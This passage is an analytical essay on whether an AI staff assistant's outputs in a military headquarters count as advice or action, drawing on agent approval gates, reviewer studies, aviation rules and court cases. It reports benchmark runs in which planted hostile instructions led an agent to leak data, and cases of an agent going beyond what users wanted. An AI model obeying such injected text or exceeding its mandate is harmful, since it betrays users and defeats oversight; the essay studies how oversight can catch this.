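Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and counted the points where different rules would have made the agent stop and ask a person. All the runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of them, the benchmark included a hostile instruction in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and in 29 of the 47 the researchers could link the success to a particular call.

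A read/write rule that requires approval before every write would have paused 18 of those 29 calls, while the researchers' session guard would have paused all 29. Once a session has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times and the read/write rule 1,895 times, about 1.6 times per run for each.

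This large gain for nine extra questions has little to do with reversibility, because all eleven additional catches depend on treating a request for a web page as a possible leak. When the researchers treated such requests as ordinary reads, their scheme caught the same 18 calls as the read/write rule and asked for approval 1,891 times. Sorting writes by whether anyone could undo them therefore saved four approvals across 1,209 runs. Copying eligible files beforehand, so that edits to them counted as restorable, saved one more in the version with the full guard.

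This is discouraging for a headquarters that hopes to reduce approvals, although staff work may involve more private drafting than the benchmarks did. Many of the benchmark tasks were airline, retail and telecom customer service. The replay also can't show what a person would have decided at each pause or what the agent would have done next.

### When an undo destroys later work

The study's small recovery tests are its most useful part for a staff. In one, a program edited a text file and another writer sometimes changed the file afterwards. Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text, but it also erased any later changes. A three-way merge, which compares the original with both sets of changes, removed the program's edit and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out.

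In the tests with Git, which programmers use to keep successive versions of their files, undoing an ordinary commit (a saved set of changes) restored everything the researchers measured. But if a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. If the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the undo restored the files but lost the markers that showed a merge was in progress.

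In SQLite, a small database program, the researchers created a table, added a row on behalf of a later user, and then undid the first step by deleting the table. The database matched its starting state exactly, but the user's row was gone. Anyone who checked the undo by comparing the database before and after would have concluded that it had worked.

The Git and SQLite tests covered 16 situations with two sample texts each. The researchers picked situations that would test particular labels and never had two writers working at once, so the results can't show how often recovery fails in practice. They do show the need to check for later work before undoing a change. In a headquarters, the assistant might change an order on Monday and the fires officer might make a correction to it on Tuesday. If the planner then restores Sunday's version to undo the assistant's change, the battalions also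 lose the fires officer's correction.

### Asking only about what nobody can undo

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler scheme in a working system of the same name, a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, write code and handle files. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system asks the user first. Scrolling down a page never is, so the system does it without asking. Clicking a button might be, depending on the button, so a separate language model decides whether each proposed click needs the user's approval.

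Most of the interesting staff outputs would be in the "maybe" group, including saving a file. A language model that judges each save can be wrong, just as the assistant can.

Mozannar and colleagues watched twelve people use the system for an hour each. Six thought it hadn't needed to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, while two were happy to approve more actions than strictly necessary. People wanted to be asked about payments, subscriptions and sending emails. Their reasons had more to do with risk than with reversibility, though risky actions in shopping are often also hard to undo.

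A stricter gate can get in the way of the work, since an agent whose job is to change other people's bookings can't do much if it may only take steps it can reverse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each call from 0 to 1 for how well the agent could reverse it, and gives a sequence of calls the score of its lowest-scoring step. Any effect on an outside party scores 0. If a cancellation fee lowers a booking's score by a quarter, the booking gets at most 0.75, and POLAR blocks anything under 0.80. On simulated customer-service tasks, the gate improved average results in eight of 18 combinations of model and task. Four weaker models did better at airline bookings, but the two strongest did worse there, and five of the six did worse at retail.

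### Recalled orders and advice already read

Gates like these use reversibility to determine when the assistant has to ask. It is harder to use reversibility to decide what counts as an action, because a commander can cancel almost any order. If that made an order reversible, and therefore only advice, almost no order from a headquarters would count as an action.

The philosopher Caponetto explains in *Actually, Scratch That!* that taking back an order ends the obligation it created, but only from that moment on. The order was still given, and anything people did because of it has still happened. In Caponetto's example, a boss orders an employee to copy a large number of documents by hand and withdraws the order when the work is nearly finished. The employee no longer has to copy anything but has still lost the time. A battalion that receives an order at 0900 to go north and a cancellation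 at 1000 has spent an hour driving, and the enemy may have seen it on the road.

A defender of the criterion can reply that the hour's drive is a lasting effect on someone else, so the order was an action. This classifies the order correctly, but it also means we learn very little from whether the sender can withdraw an output, because what matters is what other people have done in the meantime.

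Advice causes the opposite problem. Once the planner has read the comparison of three routes, nobody can return the planner to the state of not having read it. In a world with only those two states, the comparison gets a relative reachability score of 0.5, the same as showing a draft order to one of two battalions. By this standard, every output that anyone reads is irreversible, including the comparison, which is the clearest piece of advice among the eight outputs.

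Waghmare and Sufi avoid this because their third requirement concerns only outsiders, so the battalion's reading counts but the planner's doesn't. But someone has to decide who is an outsider, which means deciding where to draw the boundary. The reversibility criterion therefore can't replace the boundary criterion, because it gives sensible answers only after someone has drawn a boundary.

Whether an effect can be undone is also a poor guide to how much it matters. A typing error in a message to a neighbouring unit is permanent but usually harmless. A convoy that the assistant sends down the wrong road can turn round and come back, but it may first spend perhaps six hours within range of enemy artillery. Waghmare and Sufi say that an action can be compensable and still do serious harm, and they don't offer their classes as a substitute for judging severity or authority.

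### The last moment when review can help

Reversibility is easier to defend as a guide to when someone should review an output. An officer reviews a message to change it or stop it. After an irreversible step, the officer can still find out who was at fault and prevent a repeat, but can no longer change or stop that message. Shi and DiFranzo write in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that a checkpoint placed after a payment or the delivery of a message "records consent too late".

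Zhai and colleagues make the same point about changes of plan. If a user changes the instructions partway through a task, an agent can reverse some of its earlier steps exactly, must take extra steps to compensate for others, and cannot undo the rest. A better model would not change this, because better planning cannot undo an email that has already been sent. They present this as a formal result, but it follows directly from how they define the three kinds of step, so it clarifies the idea without adding evidence for it.

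In their 1,008 runs with simulated tools, an agent that kept track of the classes and went back only as far as the earliest conflicting step did about as well as one that started over, and threw away about one-fifteenth as much finished work. They suggest leaving irreversible steps until late in a task. For a staff assistant, that would mean finishing and checking all the drafts before sending any of them.

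A brigade may have trouble finding out which steps those are. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described how the agent used tools, but only six made clear where a person could step in, and only two explained how to recover from a mistake. The audit covers what developers publish, so some systems may have undocumented recovery features.

This defence supports only the narrower claim that a headquarters should finish its review before an output's effect becomes irreversible. It would be odd to call the output only advice until then, because the sent message, the sensor request and the issued order all change what other people are doing well before it is too late to intervene.

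### Three outputs against the clock

The shared draft is easy to reverse at first. If the planner deletes the file within the first few minutes and the access log shows that no battalion has opened it, all three requirements for exact restoration hold. Once a logistics officer has read the draft, deleting it can't remove what the officer has learned. The runtime has to classify the save before it happens, when nobody can know who will open the file or how soon. Because the folder is there for battalions to read, the cautious choice is to treat the save as a disclosure. A headquarters could also hide new files from the battalions for ten minutes to give the planner time to withdraw a draft.

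The sensor request passes through several classes as collection approaches. Under the commercial satellite company Capella Space's *Capella Tasking Cancellation Policy Overview*, a customer can cancel free of charge more than 72 hours before the satellite collects its first image, for a quarter of the price until 12 hours before, and for the full price until three hours before, after which cancellation is no longer possible. Planet allows no cancellation of its assured orders in the last 24 hours, and Maxar's *Canceling Tasking Requests* sets the same limit for one of its two types of request. At eight in the evening, with collection due at six the next morning, a brigade could still cancel the Capella image at full price, but not a Planet assured order or a Maxar request of that type.

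A military drone queue may have no published fees, but its requests go through similar stages. Before anyone has changed the drone's schedule, deleting the request restores the queue. Later, an operator can turn the aircraft round, but the fuel already burned is lost. If the request displaced another unit's coverage at dawn, an afternoon slot may not make up for it. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme would put the request in R3 from the start, because that class includes physical changes, and the planner would be asked every time. That seems right for a queue with no person in it, though it may be excessive for a request that the planner could withdraw two days ahead.

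The issued order is the hardest of the three to take back. The usual remedy is a fragmentary order, which compensates for the original order without erasing its effects and has to reach every unit that received it. A company that has lost radio contact will keep moving. Companies that get the cancellation will already have lost sleep, used fuel and perhaps left a good position.

Trump could halt the strike on Iran because he had approved it and knew when it was due. In the case of the issued order, no officer has read what the assistant published, so nobody at headquarters knows there is an order to cancel. It could stay in force until a battalion commander calls to ask about it.

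## Whether someone acts on it without an independent check

Suppose a watch officer had pressed "approve" on the issued order without reading it. Someone at headquarters would have known that an order existed, but the same text would have reached the same battalions. Under the independent-check criterion, it therefore doesn't matter who pressed the button. An output is in effect an action if people or software carry it out without an independent check. This covers the case that the boundary criterion could not, in which an officer approves every target on a list within seconds.

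### Four conditions and one visible sign

An independent check is a decision by a person who has four things:

- Time. The person can finish examining the output before anyone has to act on it.
- Separate information. The person can compare the output with something the assistant did not write, such as the division's order, a map or a call to the engineers.
- Competence. The person would recognise a serious error on seeing one.
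- Authority to refuse. If the person says no, the output stops there. A lieutenant who has to justify every refusal to a colonel has less of this authority than the procedure suggests.

An observer can't easily confirm any of these, since an officer looking at a screen may be reading an annex or thinking about something else. But records can show whether the officer rejects bad outputs far more often than good ones. Let c be the share of bad outputs that a reviewer rejects and f the share of good ones. A reviewer with c at 90 per cent and f at 2 per cent is checking. One who sends back every twentieth draft to look diligent, regardless of errors, has both at 5 per cent.

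Rejecting an output therefore does not prove that someone checked it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recall in *What is Human in Judgment?* that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected that output and shot the aircraft down.

A reviewer can lose independent information without noticing. In ordinary automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's recommendation, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives the recommended one too much weight. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a worse case, in which the software narrows the options before the commander knows that a choice has been made. The commander can then examine every remaining option carefully and never learn which ones the software removed.

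*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that Anthropic built for its coding agent, Claude Code. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a bad call. A staff officer, by contrast, often sees only the assistant's summary and reasons, with a button to approve the action.

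### A person nearby, or a person afterwards

"Human in the loop" usually means only that a person takes part somewhere. The planner who typed a request an hour ago is in the loop, and so is a clerk who forwards whatever arrives. Neither has checked anything. (Courts and regulators have their own tests for when a person's involvement counts.)

Monitoring after the fact is useful, but it does not count as a check. An officer who reads the message log at 1800 may find a bad message from 0900 and prevent the next one, but the neighbouring unit has had nine hours to act on the first. Live supervision can qualify as a check if the person watching has the time and knowledge to recognise a problem and can stop the process before it has an effect.

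### Advisories that pilots must follow

Large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which detects other aircraft by their transponders and works independently of air traffic control. When it detects a collision risk, it issues a "resolution advisory", such as an instruction to climb. Although this is called an advisory, guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, requires the crew to respond immediately and manoeuvre as indicated, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A letter from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, cites a matching rule that controllers must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance.

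On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the crew of a Russian airliner followed a controller's instruction to descend while their collision avoidance system (TCAS) was directing a climb. The other aircraft, a cargo plane, was also descending, as its own TCAS directed. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, then told pilots to comply with TCAS advisories even if a controller instructed the opposite. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* reproduces a European rule that also forbids manoeuvring opposite to the advisory.

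A resolution advisory is advice under the boundary criterion because it takes effect only when the pilot carries it out. But it is an action under the independent-check criterion because the pilot has only seconds to respond, must disregard any contrary instruction from the controller, and may refuse for only one reason.

Regulators examine collision avoidance equipment before airlines may rely on it, so pilots don't necessarily need to deliberate more over each output. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) refers readers to a separate circular on that approval. Nobody has certified a staff assistant's orders this way, so a brigade that makes its officers follow them has removed the officers' check on each order without adding a prior check of the system.

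TCAS also issues "traffic advisories", which point out a nearby aircraft without prescribing a manoeuvre. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested a similar difference on about 300 chess players from 55 countries. At critical moments, the software revealed the best move in some games and only flagged the moment as important in others. Players who saw the move played it and then did worse on the moves that followed. A flag helped less at that moment but also improved play afterwards. A staff assistant can likewise write "take the southern route", which makes it easy to approve with a click, or "check the load limit on the northern bridge", which sends the planner to a source outside the assistant.

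### Two hundred drafts a day

The value of a check depends on how many errors it stops. Suppose an assistant produces 200 drafts a day, and 3 per cent of them contain a serious error. If N is the number of drafts, p the error rate and c the share of errors that reviewers catch, the number of errors the brigade carries out is

E = N × p × (1 − c)

Here N × p is six bad drafts a day. The table assumes that reviewers never reject a good draft.

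| Errors caught | Errors carried out per day | Errors carried out in 30 days | Drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 | 18 | 97.3% |
| 60% | 2.4 | 72 | 98.2% |
| 5% | 5.7 | 171 | 99.85% |
| No review | 6.0 | 180 | 100% |

Reviewers who catch 5 per cent of bad drafts stop about one every three days. The brigade still carries out 95 per cent of the errors it would have carried out if the assistant had sent everything itself, and it also uses the reviewers' time. Their approval is a formality, so the drafts are effectively actions.

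A high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is checking, though. The best reviewers in the table approve 97.3 per cent of drafts because 97 per cent of the drafts are sound. Someone who rejected 2.7 per cent at random would have the same approval rate and let through 5.8 errors a day.

A better assistant also does not necessarily mean that the brigade carries out fewer errors. If developers cut the error rate tenfold, to 0.3 per cent, reviewers will rarely see a mistake and may become worse at catching them. If they catch 5 per cent of errors instead of 90 per cent, the brigade carries out 0.57 errors a day, against 0.6 before. The size of that drop is an assumption, but its direction has support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review that found people over-relied more on automation that was always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied.

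### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined an unusually large sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through the company's public interface. The data are mostly about programmers. About 73 per cent of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. Humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent of calls on complex tasks such as writing a compiler, where the work is harder to check.

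The same study followed users of Claude Code as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving anything in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, and argues that overseers need to be able to intervene but don't need to approve everything.

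Many interruptions are not checks. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections 32 per cent of the time, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17 per cent of the time, and because they already had enough help to go on alone 7 per cent of the time.

The percentages are also less certain than they look. A Claude model did the classifying, and in manual tests it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates of involvement as upper bounds. But a customer may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The data cover one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. The researchers sampled calls rather than deployments, so agents that make long series of calls count for more, and they could not separate real work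 from tests. The biggest limit for this criterion is that "in the loop" measures only whether a person is present, so the 73 per cent includes both careful readers and people who approve everything.

Later figures come closer to measuring checks. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, the requests to approve a single command or file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure had reached 97 per cent by August. When the agent presented a whole plan, however, users rejected 39 per cent. People refuse an agent more often when they have a real choice to make, so a brigade might get more checking by reviewing ten plans a day than by answering two hundred prompts.

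Most permission prompts are harmless, so a 97 per cent approval rate could reflect good judgment. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, the same as the worst reviewers in the table. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have cared less about what happened there. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with its automated reviewer.

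That reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so if the aim is to reduce errors, a headquarters would be foolish to prefer a person who catches one in seven. But the reviewer is not an independent check as defined here, because no person decides anything. Software that looks for destructive commands would probably pass an order containing an invented phase line, and no officer would have taken responsibility for going ahead. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

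### Reviewers who felt sure

Mistakes that look like finished work are harder to catch than an obviously dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks participants had to run. The instructions warned that passing those checks did not guarantee correct code.

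Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28 per cent) in the first round. They then saw how their solutions had done, and resolved 18 of 35 (51 per cent) in the second. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived (79 per cent). Asking reviewers how confident they are therefore reveals very little, and it is more useful to ask how thoroughly they checked. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 where participants caught the defect and 3.49 where they missed it, and people who rated themselves more thorough than usual had generally spent longer on the task and run the code more often.

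Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish how careful people feel from what they visibly do and from whether they resolve the defect. Running a few generic tests looks like oversight but often finds nothing.

Tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes when people caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. At the slower rate, reviewing 200 drafts would take 36 hours, while one officer on an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. The coding times include work with the agent, so a short message would need less. Self-described beginners in the programming language resolved 17 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that a fires annex needs a reviewer who knows artillery, whether or not that person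 knows the software.

Better displays may not make people's checks more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors in a log of the agent's steps. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

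*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so people need to supervise the work as it happens. In the briefing at the Command and General Staff College, for example, a reader of the finished slides could not tell what an earlier agent had left out. A reviewer with the original orders could, which is why the criterion requires separate information and not just a second look.

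### Soldiers and machine advice

Experiments with military tasks are more encouraging. In 2022, before chatbots were common, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. Each person judged whether ten aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an answer that was randomly right or wrong, and the person could change theirs. Over-reliance on the AI resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

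Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 of the earlier respondents of similar age and education. On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, counting trials with right and wrong advice together. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested.

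Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in 44 to 45 per cent of trials, which they interpret as distrust of algorithms. That figure is probably too high. The 516 cadet trials almost exactly match the number expected if the count includes every easy picture with AI advice. Many of those cadets would already have had the right answer and no reason to switch.

*Black Box Warfare*, which Yahli Shereshevsky wrote with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross and published in July in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to real targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve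 a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially where collateral damage would be high. More detailed information removed the gap, and the experiments found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limits.

It is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers defer to machines by default. But general reluctance is not an independent check, because a reviewer can approve fewer machine-suggested strikes overall and still be unable to tell a bad one from a good one.

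In Australia in 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked people to decide whether to shoot in simulated scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes.

These results are more consistent with the programmers' failures than they first appear. The cadets and the Australian participants could look at a picture and judge it for themselves. The programmers had to find a flaw in agent-written code that had passed the automatic checks, and the paid testers did worst when the dangerous command came after 50 or more other prompts. A staff officer far down a long ranked list, with no imagery, is in a similar position to the programmers and testers. This comparison draws on very different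 studies, none of which tested an officer on the fourth night of an operation, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that controlled research on oversight consists mostly of artificial verification tasks.

### When the class changes overnight

The criterion makes an output's class depend on the reader's habits, which a rule-writer will find hard to accept, because a commander can't write a standing procedure around a label that changes during a shift. A target list is advice if a major compares each target with imagery on Monday, but the same software is producing actions if a captain takes over on Tuesday and approves everything. The class may change even faster. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are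 small, but they suggest that the caution prompted by a failure can wear off within a single task.

The assistant can't see whether anyone checked its output. The runtime records only a click and perhaps the time since the draft appeared, which doesn't show whether the officer spent that time comparing the draft with a map or doing something else. The model therefore can't follow an instruction to send only what an officer has properly checked.

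A headquarters can reduce both problems by classifying a whole workflow in advance, based on measured results, instead of classifying each output as it appears. Existing rejection records provide some of those results, but they don't include the errors that everyone missed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known-bad outputs in the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends capping each reviewer's load and having people make some decisions themselves so that they stay in practice.

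A brigade could plant two flawed drafts a day for ten days, 20 in total. The runtime would have to block them even if a reviewer approved them, much as Anthropic made sure that its dangerous command could not run. A reviewer who catches 5 per cent of errors on average would find five or more of the 20 less than 1 per cent of the time, so even this small test is enough to identify someone who approves almost everything. It is much less precise for competent reviewers. If they catch 12 of the 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent.

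The headquarters must also choose a pass mark. If it will tolerate T serious errors a day, the formula above gives the catch rate it needs:

c ≥ 1 − T / (N × p)

If there are six bad drafts a day and only one can be allowed through, reviewers must catch at least five, or about 83 per cent. For a list of targets, the tolerance would be far lower and the required rate close to 100 per cent. The criterion does not set the tolerance, T, which depends on how much harm an error would do. An untested workflow should count as action, because otherwise a headquarters could keep the label "advice" by never measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

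Planted errors have to resemble real ones. An obvious error, such as a draft that sends a battalion into the sea, tests only whether the reviewer is paying any attention. A movement time that is 40 minutes too short is closer to the mistakes that section chiefs caught at Fort Polk. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors and look only for those, so whoever writes them should keep changing them. If vigilance fades within a shift, some tests need to come at the end of one.

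### The approved list and the private draft

The officer who approves a ranked list of targets has the formal authority to reject one, and probably the competence, but on the facts given lacks the time. If the officer has only the list to look at, the officer also lacks separate information. The approved list is therefore an action in effect. This is a better answer than the boundary criterion's, which classifies the list as advice.

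A quick approval does not show whether the officer made an independent check. An officer who spent the previous day studying the same sites could confirm each one in seconds and still be making a real decision. The argument over Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets in Gaza, is partly about how quickly operators approved them. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage that a reader quoted beneath Schneier's post, refers to reports that operators approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post investigation, think the early accounts of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Records of how often officers refused a target, and whether the refused targets were bad, would be better evidence than approval times.

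A high volume of targets doesn't make rushed approvals inevitable. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with a system that produces fifty in a day. At that rate, one officer on an eight-hour shift could still spend more than nine minutes on each target, so if approvals take seconds, someone has decided to run the process that way.

The private draft is advice when the assistant saves it, since nobody has yet acted on it. It remains advice if the planner compares it with the division's order and corrects it. If the planner instead pastes it into a message and sends it unread, the assistant has in effect issued an order. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found people who apparently sent AI-written personal messages word for word, including some who later regretted it and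 said "it wasn't me". Severe cases of the problems it studied were rare, and these messages were personal, not military.

So the criterion can't classify a private draft when the assistant saves it. The runtime could still hold any outgoing text that matches a saved draft word for word until a second officer has read it. That rule would apply to a planner who pasted the draft without reading it, but also to one who read every line and found nothing to change.

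## How law decides when a recommendation is a decision

Courts and regulators were separating recommendations from decisions long before headquarters had AI assistants. The planner who sends a draft without reading it resembles a bank clerk who refuses every applicant with a low credit score. The applicant's rights may depend on whether the clerk made the decision or the score determined it, so a judge eventually has to decide which. Nobody wrote these rules for a brigade, and several exclude military operations, but judges and officials have had to apply them to real documents and software.

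### Two endangered fish

In US administrative law, when someone sues over a government document, the court may have to decide whether the document is a decision or only advice. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge "final agency action" in court, so an agency facing a lawsuit has a reason to argue that it only gave advice.

The leading case, *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), concerned the Klamath Project, a system of lakes, dams and canals in California and Oregon that the Bureau of Reclamation runs. In 1992 the Bureau told the Fish and Wildlife Service that the project might harm two endangered fish, the Lost River sucker and the shortnose sucker. The Service replied with a biological opinion, the written assessment that the Endangered Species Act requires in such cases. The Service concluded that the project was likely to jeopardize both species and proposed minimum water levels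 in two reservoirs. The Bureau agreed to comply. Two irrigation districts and the operators of two ranches then sued the Service but not the Bureau, even though the Bureau controlled the water.

The government replied that the Bureau still decided how much water to release, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead. To have standing, the right to bring a case, the ranchers had to trace their loss to the opinion, but the opinion did not have to be the last step before the loss. The opinion was advisory in theory, but it had a "powerful coercive effect" on the Bureau. It came with a statement of the conditions under which the Bureau could lawfully harm some of the fish. The Bureau could ignore those conditions, but its staff would then risk civil and criminal penalties.

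The test for whether the opinion was "final" was separate and stricter. According to Hickman (2023), the Court drew two conditions from its earlier cases. The action must complete the agency's decision-making, which rules out anything tentative, and it must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. The opinion met both because the Service had finished its work and the result changed what the Bureau could lawfully do.

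So the opinion's practical influence gave the ranchers standing, but its legal consequences made it final. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Bennett* effectively replaced the approach of earlier decisions, which had treated an action as final if it had an "immediate and practical impact". The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same two conditions in 2016, when it held that an Army Corps of Engineers ruling on whether land contained protected waters was final.

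A document can meet both conditions before its recipient does anything. *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries* (2011) concerned a biological opinion on insecticides that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was deciding whether to reregister. A lower court had dismissed the case because the EPA had not yet acted on the opinion, but a federal appeals court held that the opinion was already final. A headquarters could therefore apply this test when the assistant produces an output, before anyone acts on it.

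### Reports a president could reject

In the 1990 census, the Commerce Department counted military personnel stationed overseas as residents of their home states. This moved one seat in the House of Representatives from Massachusetts to Washington State. Massachusetts sued and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). The commerce secretary's report went to the President, who could order changes before sending the figures to Congress. LexPlug's case summary, *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, therefore describes the report as a tentative recommendation.

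The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) extended this reasoning to military bases. Under a 1990 law, the defence secretary and an independent commission recommended bases for closure, and the President had to accept or reject the whole package. In July 1991 the President approved the closure or realignment of 82 bases, including the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. The shipyard's defenders complained, among other things, that the commission had not held the public hearings the law required. The Court held that the secretary's and commission's reports could not be challenged as final agency action because they had "no direct consequences" and only the President's approval could close a base.

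In *Dalton*, the President could not keep the Philadelphia shipyard open without also rejecting the other 81 recommendations. The result depended only on his authority to refuse, which is one of the four things an independent check needs. It did not matter how long he had spent on the package or whether presidents ever rejected one.

That authority also explains the different result in *Bennett*. A Bureau official who ignored the biological opinion risked prosecution, whereas a president could lawfully reject the list of bases. On this approach, a recommendation becomes a decision when refusing it carries legal risk.

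The approach can leave both the recommendation and the final decision beyond challenge. The shipyard's defenders could not use the Administrative Procedure Act against the people who had prepared the list, and they could not use it against the President's approval either, because the Act does not treat the President as an agency.

### A score that refused a loan

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, closed a similar gap in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, legislation authorises them with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

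The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

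The Court disagreed, in three steps.

1. A "decision" can be any act that significantly affects a person, and calculating a score can be such an act.
2. SCHUFA produced its scores by automated processing.
3. The effect was significant because, as the German court had found, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

Producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit, even if a bank employee signs the refusal letter.

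The Court was also worried that OQ would get no explanation if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not owe OQ one, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A brigade could be in the same position if an officer approved a target list whose ranking only a contractor understood.

This is the independent-check criterion in legal form, applied to a whole pattern of decisions. It depends on evidence about how readers use the output. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behaved, so the same score could be mere information for a lender that used it differently. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes "determining".

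A high refusal rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, since a careful bank would also refuse most applicants with low scores if the scores were accurate. The Court did not have to tell careful lenders from careless ones, because the German court's question was based on the assumption that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A headquarters would have to tell careful staff from careless staff, perhaps by planting errors in the assistant's recommendations to see whether staff catch them.

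Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In May, the law firm Legance (2026) described the proposal as in stalemate. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the GDPR amendments had fallen well behind the package's AI provisions, on which negotiators had already agreed. The SCHUFA ruling on the existing text therefore still applied in mid-2026.

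### Meaningful human involvement

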